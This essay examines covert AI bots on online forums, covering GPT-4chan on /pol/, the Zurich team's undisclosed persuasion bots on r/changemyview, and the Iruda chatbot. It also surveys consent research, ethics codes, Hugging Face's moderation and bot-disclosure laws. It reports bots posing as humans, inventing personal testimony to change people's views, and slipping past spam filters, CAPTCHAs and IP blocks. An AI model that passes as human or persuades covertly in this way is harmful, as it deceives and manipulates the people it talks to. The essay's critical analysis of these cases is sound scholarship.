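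After eight weeks, these users' views had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile. A single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade people shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move the same person to about the 64th percentile. The covert chatbots had to wait for a suitable moment, so many users may have seen few arguments.

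This makes it unlikely that GPT-4chan's brief run changed the average /pol/ user's politics much, and Ring did not claim that it had. He suggested that it might have pushed one person too far, and a small average effect doesn't rule that out. In a forum, unlike in a private conversation with a chatbot, ten bots can also look like ten people who agree. Someone who discounts one stranger's opinion might still be impressed when everybody in the thread seems to share it.

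### Suspicion and trust

After GPT-4chan stopped posting, /pol/ users went on accusing each other of being bots. On r/changemyview, according to the Zurich draft, nobody raised the possibility of bots during the experiment, so the doubt there began with the disclosure. But the researchers reported that Reddit's spam filters had hidden 21 of their 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*.

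Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, who asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. It also quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who thought the reaction on the forum was itself evidence of harm. One reader commented below the article that they would stop letting anything online change their mind if bots became common. Another answered Gilbert's question by saying that the trust had been misplaced from the start.

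These are reactions and predictions. To measure the damage, somebody would have to compare how often members posted, awarded deltas and accused each other before and after 26 April 2025. Deltas would be especially informative, because a member who suspects a bot has less reason to admit being persuaded.

A few bots can also cause many false accusations, which mostly harm human members. Suppose a reader judges 80% of posts correctly, as Pagan and colleagues' classifier did at its best, on a forum where bots write 100 of every 1,000 posts. The reader will suspect 80 of the bots' posts, but also 180 of the 900 that people wrote, so more than two-thirds of the suspicions are wrong. If bots write only 10 posts in 1,000, about 96% are wrong.

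The bots on r/changemyview relied heavily on personal testimony, so readers who know about the case may doubt the next real survivor of abuse. People with painful experiences to report are probably the most exposed to this doubt.

Members can't easily prove they are human either. Reddit asks for proof only when it already suspects that an account is a bot, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). In small communities, people can rely on knowing each other instead. Another commenter at Retraction Watch belonged to a close-knit Reddit group about a 15-year-old video game and had no doubt that its members were human, having gotten to know many of them well. Users of an anonymous board like /pol/ can hardly get to know each other that way.

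## Surveys, ethics codes and court rulings: consent and the duties of researchers

The moderators of r/changemyview objected that the Zurich team had experimented on users without their knowledge. That objection would still be valid even if trust on the forum had recovered within a week.

The people whose posts train a bot to imitate a community and the people who meet the bot may both have a claim to be asked for consent. One group can consent without the other. Users of Iruda, a Korean chatbot, knew they were talking to a program, but the program had learned from the private messages of people who had not agreed to that. Kilcher did not have consent from either group for GPT-4chan, and neither did the Zurich team for the bot it had fine-tuned on the forum's own comments.

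### What users say about the use of their posts

Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes conducted the best-known survey on consent to having one's posts studied. In July 2016 they questioned 368 Twitter users recruited through Mechanical Turk, and reported the answers of the 268 who mainly used public accounts. Of these, 61% had not known that researchers sometimes study tweets, and 65% thought researchers should not be able to do so without permission. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* cites the survey as a sign that researchers' assumptions can conflict with users' expectations.

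Of the same people, 53% said they would let a university researcher use one of their tweets if asked, 14% said they would refuse, and the rest said it would depend. If they could opt out of all academic research, 29% would and 46% would not. Many of them therefore seem to have minded not being asked more than they minded the research.

Their answers also depended heavily on the details. The table shows, for each condition, the share who would feel somewhat or very uncomfortable if a study used one of their tweets.

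| Condition | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| A computer program analysed it and no researcher read it | 17% |
| It was one of millions of tweets | 21% |
| The paper quoted it anonymously | 26% |
| Researchers read it | 37% |
| The paper quoted it with the username | 56% |
| The user had since deleted it | 64% |
| Nobody informed the user | 67% |

Training a model on the /pol/ archive resembles the conditions survey respondents minded least, because a program processes millions of posts and nobody has to read them. It also resembles the conditions they minded most, because nobody informed the board's users and 4chan had deleted every archived thread from its site, though the users hadn't chosen that. Fiesler and Proferes did not ask about a program that would write new posts in the respondents' style and publish them on the same site, so their figures don't measure how people feel about that.

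Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak extended this kind of survey to dating apps, Instagram and Reddit. They described research scenarios, varying the details to find out how a platform and its features affect what its users will accept.

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 people who work on AI in universities or companies about AI training. Of the public, 90% opposed letting companies train models on public data without explicit consent, and 4% supported it. Among the practitioners, 64% opposed it and 31% supported it.

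The two surveys differ too much to show that opinion has hardened since 2016. Fiesler and Proferes asked about academic research, and people may object more when a company profits. Loakman and Lin recruited respondents through university email lists, social media and a survey exchange, and most of them lived in Europe. There is better evidence that practitioners, who decide whether to ask for consent, care less about it than the people they would be asking, because both groups answered the same question. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners find it a burden to trace and contact rights-holders, and that faster development can help their pay and careers.

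Some users learn about the training long after it has started. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects social media comments about AI harms, includes one from a user who had only just discovered that an AI company had been training on a platform's posts for two years. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), an interview study, introduces the "reluctant data contributor", who would withdraw their data if they had enough information and the opportunity. One interviewee, a volunteer who was also a researcher, understood that language models were learning from her work but could do nothing about it. Neither source shows how common such people are, but the volunteer's case shows that knowing about the training doesn't amount to consent when a person can't refuse.

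### Whether public, anonymous or cruel posts need consent

Researchers often treat a public post as free to use. Adams (2024), in *'Scraping' Reddit posts for academic research?*, accepts that public availability may seem a reason to copy, analyse and archive posts indefinitely, but argues that this overlooks several ethical problems. Someone who describes an illness in a support forum is writing for others who have it. *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), a critique of using language models in place of research participants, asks researchers to consider the people whose words were used to train a model as well as the people they deal with directly.

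A journal retracted an analysis of posts from r/schizophrenia after members of the forum objected to the lack of consent and doubted that the posts were really anonymous, according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* (2025). A British-based team had collected and anonymised the posts and published the analysis in June 2024. The case involves people discussing their diagnosis of a serious illness, so it doesn't establish that researchers need the author's permission for every public post they use.

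A site's permission doesn't replace the author's either. If 4chan or Reddit lets a company collect its threads, the people who wrote them still haven't been consulted. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of 14,000 web domains whose text is used to train AI, notes that forums often host material that belongs to other people, and that no adequate tools exist for separating out the text of people who don't consent.

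Anonymity prevents readers from connecting a post with a real person, but the writer still has an interest in what happens to the post afterwards. People on Reddit delete even posts they wrote under a pseudonym or from a throwaway account. Threads on /pol/ disappear within days unless somebody saves them. A user might reasonably have expected a post to be gone by the following week, although regulars probably know that archives exist.

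Anonymity also makes individual consent impractical. A developer can't contact the author of a /pol/ post, and an author who wanted to withdraw a post would struggle to prove they wrote it. Anonymity protects only the author. A post that abuses a named woman and gives her address still identifies her.

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes to address some of these problems with "consent assemblies", in which users and non-users hear evidence and decide together whether a company may reuse a platform's data. In an invented example, the assembly refuses to let a company train image generators on old pictures, partly because the people who uploaded them could not have known that such systems would exist. The same reasoning applies to someone who posted on /pol/ in 2016. An assembly for that board would also need members of the groups its users abuse, who might well support training a hate-speech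 detector but oppose training a bot.

The strongest case for doing research without consent also concerns communities like /pol/. If researchers needed permission from every author, the members with the most to hide could prevent anyone from studying them. That argument supports collecting hateful posts to understand or detect hate, but not imitating them for entertainment.

Vee writes that "few tears should be shed" for /pol/ users who were fed their own kind of language, but adds that Kilcher deceived them. These remarks are compatible. People outside a cruel community have good reason to study its posts without asking, because they have to live with the results, but the cruelty doesn't justify lying to the community's readers, some of whom belong to the groups the posts insult or have never posted abuse.

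### Iruda and the private messages behind it

The clearest rulings on the first kind of consent come from South Korea. Around the end of 2020, the start-up Scatter Lab released Iruda (also written Lee Luda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. More than 750,000 people used it on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. Users soon complained of racist, homophobic and ableist replies, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*.

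Scatter Lab had collected conversations from KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging service, through its apps Text At and Science of Love. Users of its dating app had submitted them to get advice. The company trained Iruda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. It also put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database, from which Iruda selected its replies. A stranger could therefore receive a message that a real woman had sent privately to someone else. Kim reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that the bot gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers.

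Iruda selected its replies from real messages, so people had presumably written many of the offensive ones in private conversations. A developer can evidently end up with a discriminatory chatbot without using data from a forum known for hate, such as /pol/.

Scatter Lab maintained that its consent process raised "no legal issue", Asia Economy reported. The terms users accepted when they logged in to the apps included a clause on "New Service Development". South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission decided that this was not explicit consent, because users could not have foreseen from those words that the company would build a chatbot from their messages. Kim also faulted Scatter Lab for never asking the other person in each conversation for consent.

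On 28 April 2021 the commission imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, for eight violations. That came to about 170 won, or 15 US cents, for each person whose messages Scatter Lab had used. Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that this was the first time the commission had punished an AI company for careless use of personal data. Another violation concerned models that the company had published on the code-sharing site GitHub, together with 1,431 messages that revealed 22 first names and 34 locations.

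A private lawsuit took much longer. Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* reports that 286 people had applied to join it by 21 January 2021. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs on 12 June 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court found that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear, meaningful consent. It rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the data (replaced identifying details) and that the training was "scientific research", which Korean law exempts from consent.

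Lee (2025) reports in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* that the court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per affected user and that Scatter Lab appealed within weeks. Hogan Lovells list the case as under appeal, so the judgment may not be final. If it is upheld, private claims could become a far greater risk to developers than the regulator's penalties. Paying even the minimum to all 600,000 users would cost 60 billion won, about 580 times the regulator's penalties, although only people who sue receive anything.

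Little of this applies directly to GPT-4chan. The Korean rulings concern private messages from identifiable customers who had accepted a company's terms, while /pol/ users post publicly and mostly anonymously. The commission's question of whether people could have foreseen the use is still relevant, however. In 2016, hardly anyone posting on an imageboard could have expected a program to learn the board's style and join its threads.

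### Posts on X and the training of Grok

Posts on X are public, but many users write under their own names, and all of them have accepted the platform's terms. In July 2024 users noticed a setting, switched on by default, that allowed X to train Grok on their public posts. X treated everyone who left it on as having consented, including people who had never heard of the setting.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X for the European Union because X's European base is in Dublin. In August 2024 the commission took X to the Irish High Court. X agreed to suspend its use of personal data it had processed between 7 May and 1 August from the posts of users in the EU and neighbouring countries. In September X made this commitment permanent, and the case ended. In April 2025 the commission opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok.

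The inquiry doesn't depend only on consent, because European law also allows a company to use personal data for a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not outweigh. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. The Board said that developers may be able to rely on a legitimate interest, depending on the case, and that regulators must consider, among other things, what people could reasonably have expected. The Korean commission had asked much the same question about Iruda.

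A company's commitment to stop using certain posts does not change a model already trained on them. The company would have to retrain or withdraw that model, so users who object after training are asking for much more than users who object beforehand.

### When human-subjects review applies

In the United States, university ethics committees called institutional review boards must approve research on human subjects. Under the federal rules, research is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, either by intervening or interacting with them or by using private information that identifies them.

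This definition treats the two consents differently. A board would usually consider downloading old /pol/ posts outside its remit, because the posts are public and the researcher doesn't interact with anybody. Having a bot reply to people on /pol/ to study their reactions does count as interaction. At a university, training GPT-4chan would probably have needed no approval, but letting it post would have.

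Ethics boards do not all agree about social media data, and some researchers do more than their boards require. *Emerging Ethics Norms in Social Media Research* (Shilton, 2021) describes a survey of researchers that found emerging norms of this kind, such as being more open with the communities they study.

No ethics board reviewed GPT-4chan because, as Vee explains, Kilcher worked on it outside any institution. The federal rules cover research that US agencies conduct or fund, and universities often extend them to their other research. They do not cover a person who runs bots for a YouTube video. Kilcher first planned to write a paper, which would have looked much like research as the rules define it. He dropped the paper, but the people on /pol/ read the same posts they would have read if he had written it.

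Kurenkov, writing in The Gradient, considers the defence that Kilcher deployed the bot for YouTube, so the norms of research don't apply. He agrees, but still considers the deployment somewhat unethical. That seems right. No committee had the authority to stop Kilcher because he wasn't doing research, but people owe each other honesty outside research too.

### Deception and debriefing

Research codes allow some deception. Under the US rules, a review board can waive consent if the study involves no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver and does not adversely affect the subjects' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also debrief the subjects by giving them the relevant information afterwards.

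The American Psychological Association's code is stricter in some ways. Psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no honest method would work. They may not deceive people about anything likely to cause severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception no later than the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data. The Association of Internet Researchers prefers guidance to fixed rules, and its principles include giving more protection to more vulnerable communities.

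Kilcher's best argument under these codes is that the risk was minimal. Under the US rules, a risk is minimal if it is no greater than the risks people ordinarily meet in daily life, and regular readers of /pol/ meet abuse there every day. But a review board might use the daily life of an average healthy person as the standard, and would then find it hard to approve thousands of hateful posts. It would also have to consider readers who were new to /pol/.

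He would have had more trouble showing that the deception was necessary. In a Turing test, people must not know which posts come from a machine, but they can know that some do. A researcher could recruit volunteers, warn them about the content and ask them to pick out the machine's posts in a set of real and generated threads. This would also have produced better data than running the bot on /pol/ for three days.

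Debriefing was late and incomplete. If the bots ran from 16 to 19 May, Kilcher explained what had happened about two weeks after their last posts. He did so in a video to his own audience, so the only /pol/ users who found out were those who watched it or heard about it from others. He could not have contacted the board's anonymous past readers individually, but a notice on the board would have reached some of them. Users who had replied to a bot also had no practical way to remove their replies from Kilcher's logs.

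The Zurich team came closer to following the codes because it told the moderators what it had done. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the team also permanently gave up the experiment's data after the public outcry.

### The open statement of June 2022

On 21 June 2022, the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". By 5 July it had 360 signatories, most of them from universities and technology companies. They included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, as well as Kurenkov and Ring, who had already criticised Kilcher. Antonis Papasavva and Savvas Zannettou, two of the researchers who had published the /pol/ archive, also signed.

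Liang and Reich wrote that the AI community lacked norms for the responsible development and deployment of large language models, but they still thought it essential "to condemn clearly irresponsible practices" (quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*). They accepted that someone could have a reasonable case for training a model on toxic speech, for instance to detect or understand it. But they condemned Kilcher's use of the model to post more than 30,000 times without identifying it as a bot.

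This explains how two of the archive's creators could sign the statement. They had published the posts for others to study, and according to Liang and Reich, the wrong began when a program started posting. Vee describes the statement as a censure of the model's release, but its heading and main charge concern the deployment. The statement doesn't settle whether Kilcher should have published the model, and it leaves out the people whose posts he trained it on.

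The strongest charge in the statement is deception, because nobody disputes the facts and the charge requires no proof of damage. The reference to violence is weaker. Liang and Reich noted that people had linked /pol/ to white-supremacist attacks, including the mass shooting in Buffalo the month before. That is a good reason to be careful with the board, but it isn't evidence of what three days of bot posts did there. They also wrote that the deployment met no test of reasonableness, but they didn't set out a test, so a developer with a less extreme project could learn little from the statement about where the limits are.

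#### The objection that it singled out one person

Dustin Tran, a research scientist at Google Brain, opposed both the unrestricted deployment of GPT-4chan and the statement. A letter condemning "a single independent researcher", he wrote, "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", and he thought there must be more civil and useful ways to respond.

Tran has a point that the dispute was unbalanced, with hundreds of people in prestigious positions condemning one man without a university's backing. But Kilcher had publicised the project himself, in a video that had 143,000 views by the time Kurenkov wrote about it. Those viewers would not have learned from a private letter that most of the field disapproved. Liang and Reich could have answered much of the objection by writing mainly about covert deployment, with GPT-4chan as the example.

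#### The objection that no norms existed

The lack of rules acknowledged in the statement's first lines does not excuse the deception. Researchers had written down the duty to be honest with experimental subjects decades before anyone built a language model. Kilcher had also written a relevant norm himself, since his model card strongly recommended against deploying the model without strict limits. The objection that it seems unfair to censure someone under unwritten rules applies more strongly to publishing the model, on which there was no agreement.

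#### Who "the AI community" is

Vee raises the more fundamental question of whether "the AI community" exists and, if it does, who should control its guidelines. AI research used to happen mostly in elite institutions. By 2022, anyone could get models, datasets and courses for free, and more of the work was happening outside universities than inside. In her view, a couple of hundred credentialed researchers were writing to thousands or perhaps millions of enthusiasts who had never agreed to their norms.

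Vee also asks how far the responsibility extends. Kilcher relied on the anonymous posters, the researchers who collected their posts, OpenAI's earlier work on language models, and Hugging Face. She wonders whether the makers of such tools deserve censure too.

Several groups contributed to Kilcher's bot to different degrees. The makers of general language models had no particular reason to think of /pol/, but Papasavva, Zannettou and their colleagues did, because they had published the board's posts for anyone to download. Kurenkov notes that someone with worse intentions could have used the archive to build a hate-speech bot without making a video about it. Only Kilcher decided to post the output to people who didn't know what it was, and he could have stopped at any time.

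Vee is right that the signatories could not bind independent developers. But a norm can have some effect on people who never agreed to it, because they depend on hosts, employers and publishers who may have agreed to it.

### The argument over publishing the model

Some critics of the deployment did not object to the model's existence. Oakden-Rayner wrote that there was "nothing wrong with making a 4chan-based model and testing how it behaves". Kurenkov accepted that researchers could use GPT-4chan to generate extra examples for training hate-speech detectors, and that publishing it would save them time.

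He objected to the way Kilcher published it. At least four earlier projects had trained or used models to generate hate speech for detection research, and none had released a model trained for that purpose. One was ToxiGen, whose creators publicly weighed the possible misuse against the benefits and asked people to fill in a form about their intentions before downloading the data. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it worried about misuse. Kilcher already required researchers to write to him for the logs, so he could have done the same with the model. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face beforehand, but its gating tool, which limits downloads to approved people, was not ready.

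Kilcher argued that others already had the tools to build such a bot. Researchers had those tools too, so by his argument publishing the model had less benefit as well as less harm. Publication most helped people who wanted a /pol/ bot but lacked the skill or equipment to make one. Kurenkov thought that most of the 1,400 or more downloads were clearly not for research. That is plausible, but nobody has published who downloaded the model or why, and many may have just been curious.

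The decisive reason to restrict access at first is that a developer can loosen restrictions later but can't effectively tighten them once people have copies. Kilcher could have started with approved researchers and opened the model to everybody a month later, but neither he nor Hugging Face could get copies back from strangers. Under restricted access, a serious researcher would have had to send an email and perhaps wait a few days.

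Gating excludes independent researchers like Kilcher if access requires a university address, and somebody has to decide who counts as legitimate. Oakden-Rayner wanted Hugging Face, as the "model custodian", to review the harm that models on its site might cause and to put harmful ones behind approval or usage agreements. She argued that medicine has a strong culture of ethics because of its awful history of harming people. Her proposal would give a private company a role that universities give to committees, and the company's decisions would affect people who had no say in them.

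Vee considers both the deception and the release clear violations of the standards that review boards apply, but she is probably wrong about the release. Under US rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's results among its risks, so a board that approved the training might never have considered what strangers would do with the model.

### Norms written down since 2022

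Machine-learning conferences have filled part of this gap. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has adopted a code of ethics, and authors must state on its checklist whether they obtained ethical approval for research with human subjects and what safeguards they have for models with a high risk of misuse. Kilcher would have had to answer both questions if he had gone ahead with his paper and submitted it there, but the checklist doesn't apply to YouTubers who don't write papers.

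The University of Zurich's ethics commission promised a stricter review, but it covers only the university's own researchers. Yotsuba's licence forbids users to show anyone the model's output without that person's prior agreement. This is the most explicit rule about readers' consent in any of these projects, though it applies to only one model.

On the first consent, South Korea is making it easier to train without asking. The lawyer Hwang Hye-jin (2026), in a column for ZDNet Korea, describes three ways in which a company can use personal data for AI without separate consent:

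- It can improve an existing service with its users' conversations, if this is reasonably related to the reason it collected them, users could foresee it, and it does not unfairly harm them. The regulator's 2026 guidelines give this as an example, and Hwang suggests an opt-out as one safeguard.
- It can develop new services with pseudonymised data as "scientific research", which may include AI development.
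- From 9 March 2027, it can use lawfully collected data for AI beyond the original purpose, if the Personal Information Protection Commission approves.

The last route is for data that would lose its value if the company pseudonymised it, such as voice recordings. The company must have safeguards and a purpose that serves the public or protects somebody's interests, and the risk of unfair harm must be markedly low.

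Scatter Lab would probably still fail under the new rule. The court has already rejected its claims that the data was pseudonymised and used for scientific research. To use the new route, the company would have to persuade the commission in advance that a chatbot repeating lovers' private messages to strangers would unfairly harm almost nobody. The rule replaces the permission of the people who wrote the messages with the judgement of a regulator. The regulator can at least examine a project before release, which individual users rarely get to do and the other people in their conversations never do.

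## Rules and enforcement records: how hosts, forums and regulators have responded

Conference checklists and university reviews bind only people who need a conference's or university's approval, but a bot's operator always needs somewhere to post and often a site to share the model. Those sites can refuse to host the bot or the model, and a government can fine the operator or the site. Microsoft and xAI could stop Tay and Grok from posting because they ran the bots. Only Kilcher could switch off GPT-4chan, so anyone else who objected had to turn to the model's host, the message board where the bot posted, or the law.

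### How Hugging Face handled GPT-4chan

Kilcher contacted Hugging Face before he published the model there. Lewis Tunstall, who worked at the company, later wrote that its gating tool had not been ready and that "we probably should have asked him to delay the release", according to The Gradient. Kilcher seems to have asked only about publishing the model. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, wrote that if Kilcher had asked about posting on 4chan, Hugging Face would probably have tried to talk him out of it.

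*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a study of sites that host other people's models, reports that Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case at the time.

Oakden-Rayner alerted a Hugging Face employee on Twitter within hours of the video's release on 3 June. After what Delangue called "a lot of internal debate", the company decided to keep the model up on two conditions, which he set out in *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page. The model card and the video had to carry clear warnings about the model and /pol/, and the widget for trying the model in a browser had to be turned off.

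Delangue called the experiment on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate" but thought the model was useful. He thought researchers could use it to test the effects of such training data and to study a part of the web that is sometimes already in the pretraining data of large models. He also cited its TruthfulQA score, but that was a poor reason to keep the model because the score was no better than chance.

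Turning off the widget dealt with the smaller risk, because the widget produced only one reply at a time, while someone who downloaded the model's files could generate thousands of posts and post them automatically. A user called smurtis made this objection and suggested disabling access until the gating tool was ready. Another user pointed out that people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times.

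Hugging Face then hurriedly released the gating tool and applied it to GPT-4chan. Soon afterwards it blocked downloads altogether. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the company described the case as unprecedented and made the block indefinite. By then, the model had been downloaded more than 1,400 times. When one user complained that they couldn't load the model, another replied with links to a copy on the Internet Archive and the accompanying files on GitHub.

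All this took less than two weeks, which is quick for a company with no policy and no working tool. But most of the downloads came before the first real restriction, so the block mainly affected latecomers, who could use the copies.

Hugging Face left the page for Kilcher's model up, with a notice. Under that notice, shown on the ykilcher page, intentionally generating harmful content "on all websites where bots are prohibited" is misuse. 4chan's rules prohibit bots, so Kilcher's own deployment there would count as misuse. The notice doesn't mention sites that allow bots, where hate speech would do as much harm. In November 2026 Kilcher's Hugging Face profile still listed the model.

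### What Hugging Face allows now

A year after the dispute, Hugging Face published a broader content policy. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) presents consent as a core value and says that the policy covers consent to what users see. The readers of /pol/ never consented to seeing GPT-4chan's posts. However, the announcement is about behaviour and content on Hugging Face, so the policy probably protects people browsing that site more than people on a forum where somebody posts a model's output.

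The Hugging Face content policy in force in October 2026 was dated 10 April 2025, according to the *Hugging Face Content Policy* page on ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms. Hugging Face can remove content, disable access to it, or suspend an account. An uploader who disagrees can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute settlement body.

Under the clauses reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, restricted content "may include" material that promotes discrimination or hate speech or involves harassment. The policy also restricts deceptive content and inauthentic behaviour, which is closer to what Kilcher did with his bots.

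A rule against hate speech is easier to apply to a comment than to a model. A model file is a list of numbers, with no readable insults until somebody runs it. Almost any language model can also produce hate speech if a user tries hard enough. The host therefore has to judge how readily a model writes such text and what people are likely to do with it. Uploaders must take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that someone will use their content to generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material. The pro-terror part could conceivably cover a model like GPT-4chan, given the attacks that people have linked to /pol/, but the requirement doesn't mention hate speech in general.

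Besides blocking models, Hugging Face has other possible responses when users flag a model as high risk. It considers showing the model less prominently and asking its owner to turn on gating, according to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. Both steps leave the model available to at least some people.

Access to the newer 4chan-trained models depends on who made them. The developers of Yotsuba, which is trained on /pol/, decide who may download it, and the frzr-labs page recorded six downloads in a month. Anyone can download v2ray's two GPT4chan models and the Assistant Pepe models. Hugging Face may have judged these models less dangerous, since v2ray left out /pol/ and Assistant Pepe is a general assistant with a 4chan style. Or it may never have examined them, because no campaign like the one against GPT-4chan drew attention to them.

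The second explanation is plausible because the company has missed problems elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users uploaded more than 5,000 image models designed to recreate real people's likenesses. Another site, Civitai, had banned these models under pressure from payment processors. Anyone comparing the two sites' lists could have found them, so Hugging Face evidently did not check uploads very closely. The case also illustrates that one host's ban achieves little if another host accepts the same files.

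### What a forum can do about a bot

4chan's site-wide rules forbid automated posting and posting through proxies or VPNs, which hide a user's real location. Kilcher ran bots and disguised their location, so he seems to have broken both rules. In a tweet that The Gradient reproduces, he said 4chan had blocked him, but not when or for how long. The bots wrote more than 30,000 posts and Kilcher turned them off himself, so the block either came late or didn't stop them.

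An anonymous board has few ways to enforce a block. A site with accounts can limit how often a new account posts, compare its behaviour with that of other accounts, and suspend it, along with the history and reputation it has built up. On 4chan, a blocked poster loses only the use of an IP address. A bot's operator can switch to another address, while other people who share the blocked one may be shut out. 4chan also requires most posters to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for programs, but programs have become good at these puzzles, and operators can pay people to solve them.

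Readers of the board also have fewer ways to identify a bot, because they can't look through a poster's history. One reader unmasked thegentlemetre on r/AskReddit that way. Kilcher's first bot posted under the flag of the Seychelles, and readers would have had much more trouble connecting its posts if he had picked a country with thousands of users on the board.

Kilcher wrote in his own defence that most websites require a login, which makes his way of posting "impossible" on them. A login requirement certainly makes it harder, but it didn't keep thegentlemetre or the Zurich team's bots off Reddit.

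X and Reddit both permit automated accounts under conditions. X's developer policy requires the operator of a bot account to state clearly what the account is and who is responsible for it. X also offers a label that links the bot to its operator's account, and it forbids automating its website with scripts instead of using its official API. Reddit allows useful bots and began to label them in 2026. It asks for proof that a human runs an account only if it already has grounds to suspect the account.

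These rules work well for operators who want to follow them, but a covert operator won't apply for the label, so the site has to detect the bot first. Reddit's spam filters caught 62% of the Zurich team's accounts. The others apparently got through, and the forum's moderators learned of the bots only from the researchers.

Thirty-four accounts run by one team can't establish how many bots Reddit catches overall. The filters may also have reacted to signs of spam, such as new accounts posting often, which a more patient operator could avoid. GPT-4chan, which posted once a minute, would probably have been easier to catch than the Zurich bots, which waited at least ten minutes before replying.

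Requiring every user to prove they are human would be a stronger barrier. It wouldn't show whether a person wrote a post, because someone can pass the check and then connect a bot to the account. Such a check would also be harder to introduce on an anonymous board, since many users go there because nothing is required of them.

### The EU's duty to disclose a bot

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system intended to interact directly with people to design it so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI. They must be told clearly, and by the first interaction at the latest. A provider is a person or organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for the system.

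This duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted that summer, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date. It also gave the makers of existing generative systems some extra months to meet a separate duty under Article 50(2) to mark machine-made text, pictures and sound in a way that software can detect.

An exception applies if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with an AI. That covers Grok's account on X, which presents itself as a chatbot, but it would not easily cover GPT-4chan. Kilcher argued that people on /pol/ expect bots, but someone who expects bots on a board may still not recognise one in a particular thread, and some users were sure that the poster from the Seychelles was human.

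Kilcher could also argue that he was a private person acting for his own amusement. The Act's exemption for purely personal, non-professional use covers only the duties of deployers, its term for those who use an AI system. Kilcher also built the bots, so a regulator could treat him as a provider. Publishing the results on a large YouTube channel would also make the activity look less private. The exemption for systems developed solely for scientific research would fit even less well, because the project was described as a prank.

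His location probably wouldn't exempt him either. The Act covers providers outside the EU if people use their system's output inside it, and 4chan has European readers. But a lawyer could dispute whether reading a post counts as using the output, and no court has ruled on a case like this.

To comply on /pol/, Kilcher would have had to label almost every post. A bot with a named account can disclose what it is in its profile, but a reader of an anonymous board may see only one of a bot's posts, so that post is their first interaction with it.

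The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. To enforce the article, national authorities first have to identify the operator. They could have identified Kilcher from his video. Without it, they would have needed 4chan's records of his IP addresses, which would have led to a service that hid his location.

The same article doesn't oblige 4chan to find undisclosed bots. It is also a poor fit for the model's host, Hugging Face, which didn't make the bot or talk to anybody on the board. While the Act was still a draft, *Moderating Model Marketplaces* argued that neither the draft nor the EU's rules for online platforms suited sites that host models.

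### California's narrower law

California has required some bots to identify themselves since July 2019. Its law prohibits using a bot to communicate with a person in the state with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the operator also intends to deceive the person about the content of the message in order to encourage a commercial purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. An operator who clearly discloses that the account is a bot does not violate this law.

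Kilcher apparently wasn't selling anything or trying to influence how anyone voted, so California's law didn't cover GPT-4chan, even though the bot posted about politics in a year of American elections and its audience surely included Californians. His deception was either an end in itself or a way to make an entertaining video, and the law covers neither. It also wouldn't have covered the invented abuse survivor on r/changemyview, because trying to change someone's opinion isn't enough unless the aim is to influence a vote.

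The law also applies only on websites and apps with at least 10 million American visitors a month for most of the preceding year. It therefore does not cover small forums, where one bot can dominate the discussion. The law does not require platforms to detect or remove bots.

The law would be much more useful against someone who used a model like GPT-4chan to campaign for a candidate on a large forum. A prosecutor would still have to prove the operator's intent, which is easier with a paid campaign than with an anonymous hobbyist.

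### The UK's Online Safety Act and 4chan

British law puts the main duty on the forum. The Online Safety Act treats a post as user-generated content even if the user posted it with an automated tool. A bot can also count as a user, provided the forum's owner doesn't control it. Many offences depend on intent, which a bot lacks, so the forum must consider the intent of the person who presumably controls the bot.

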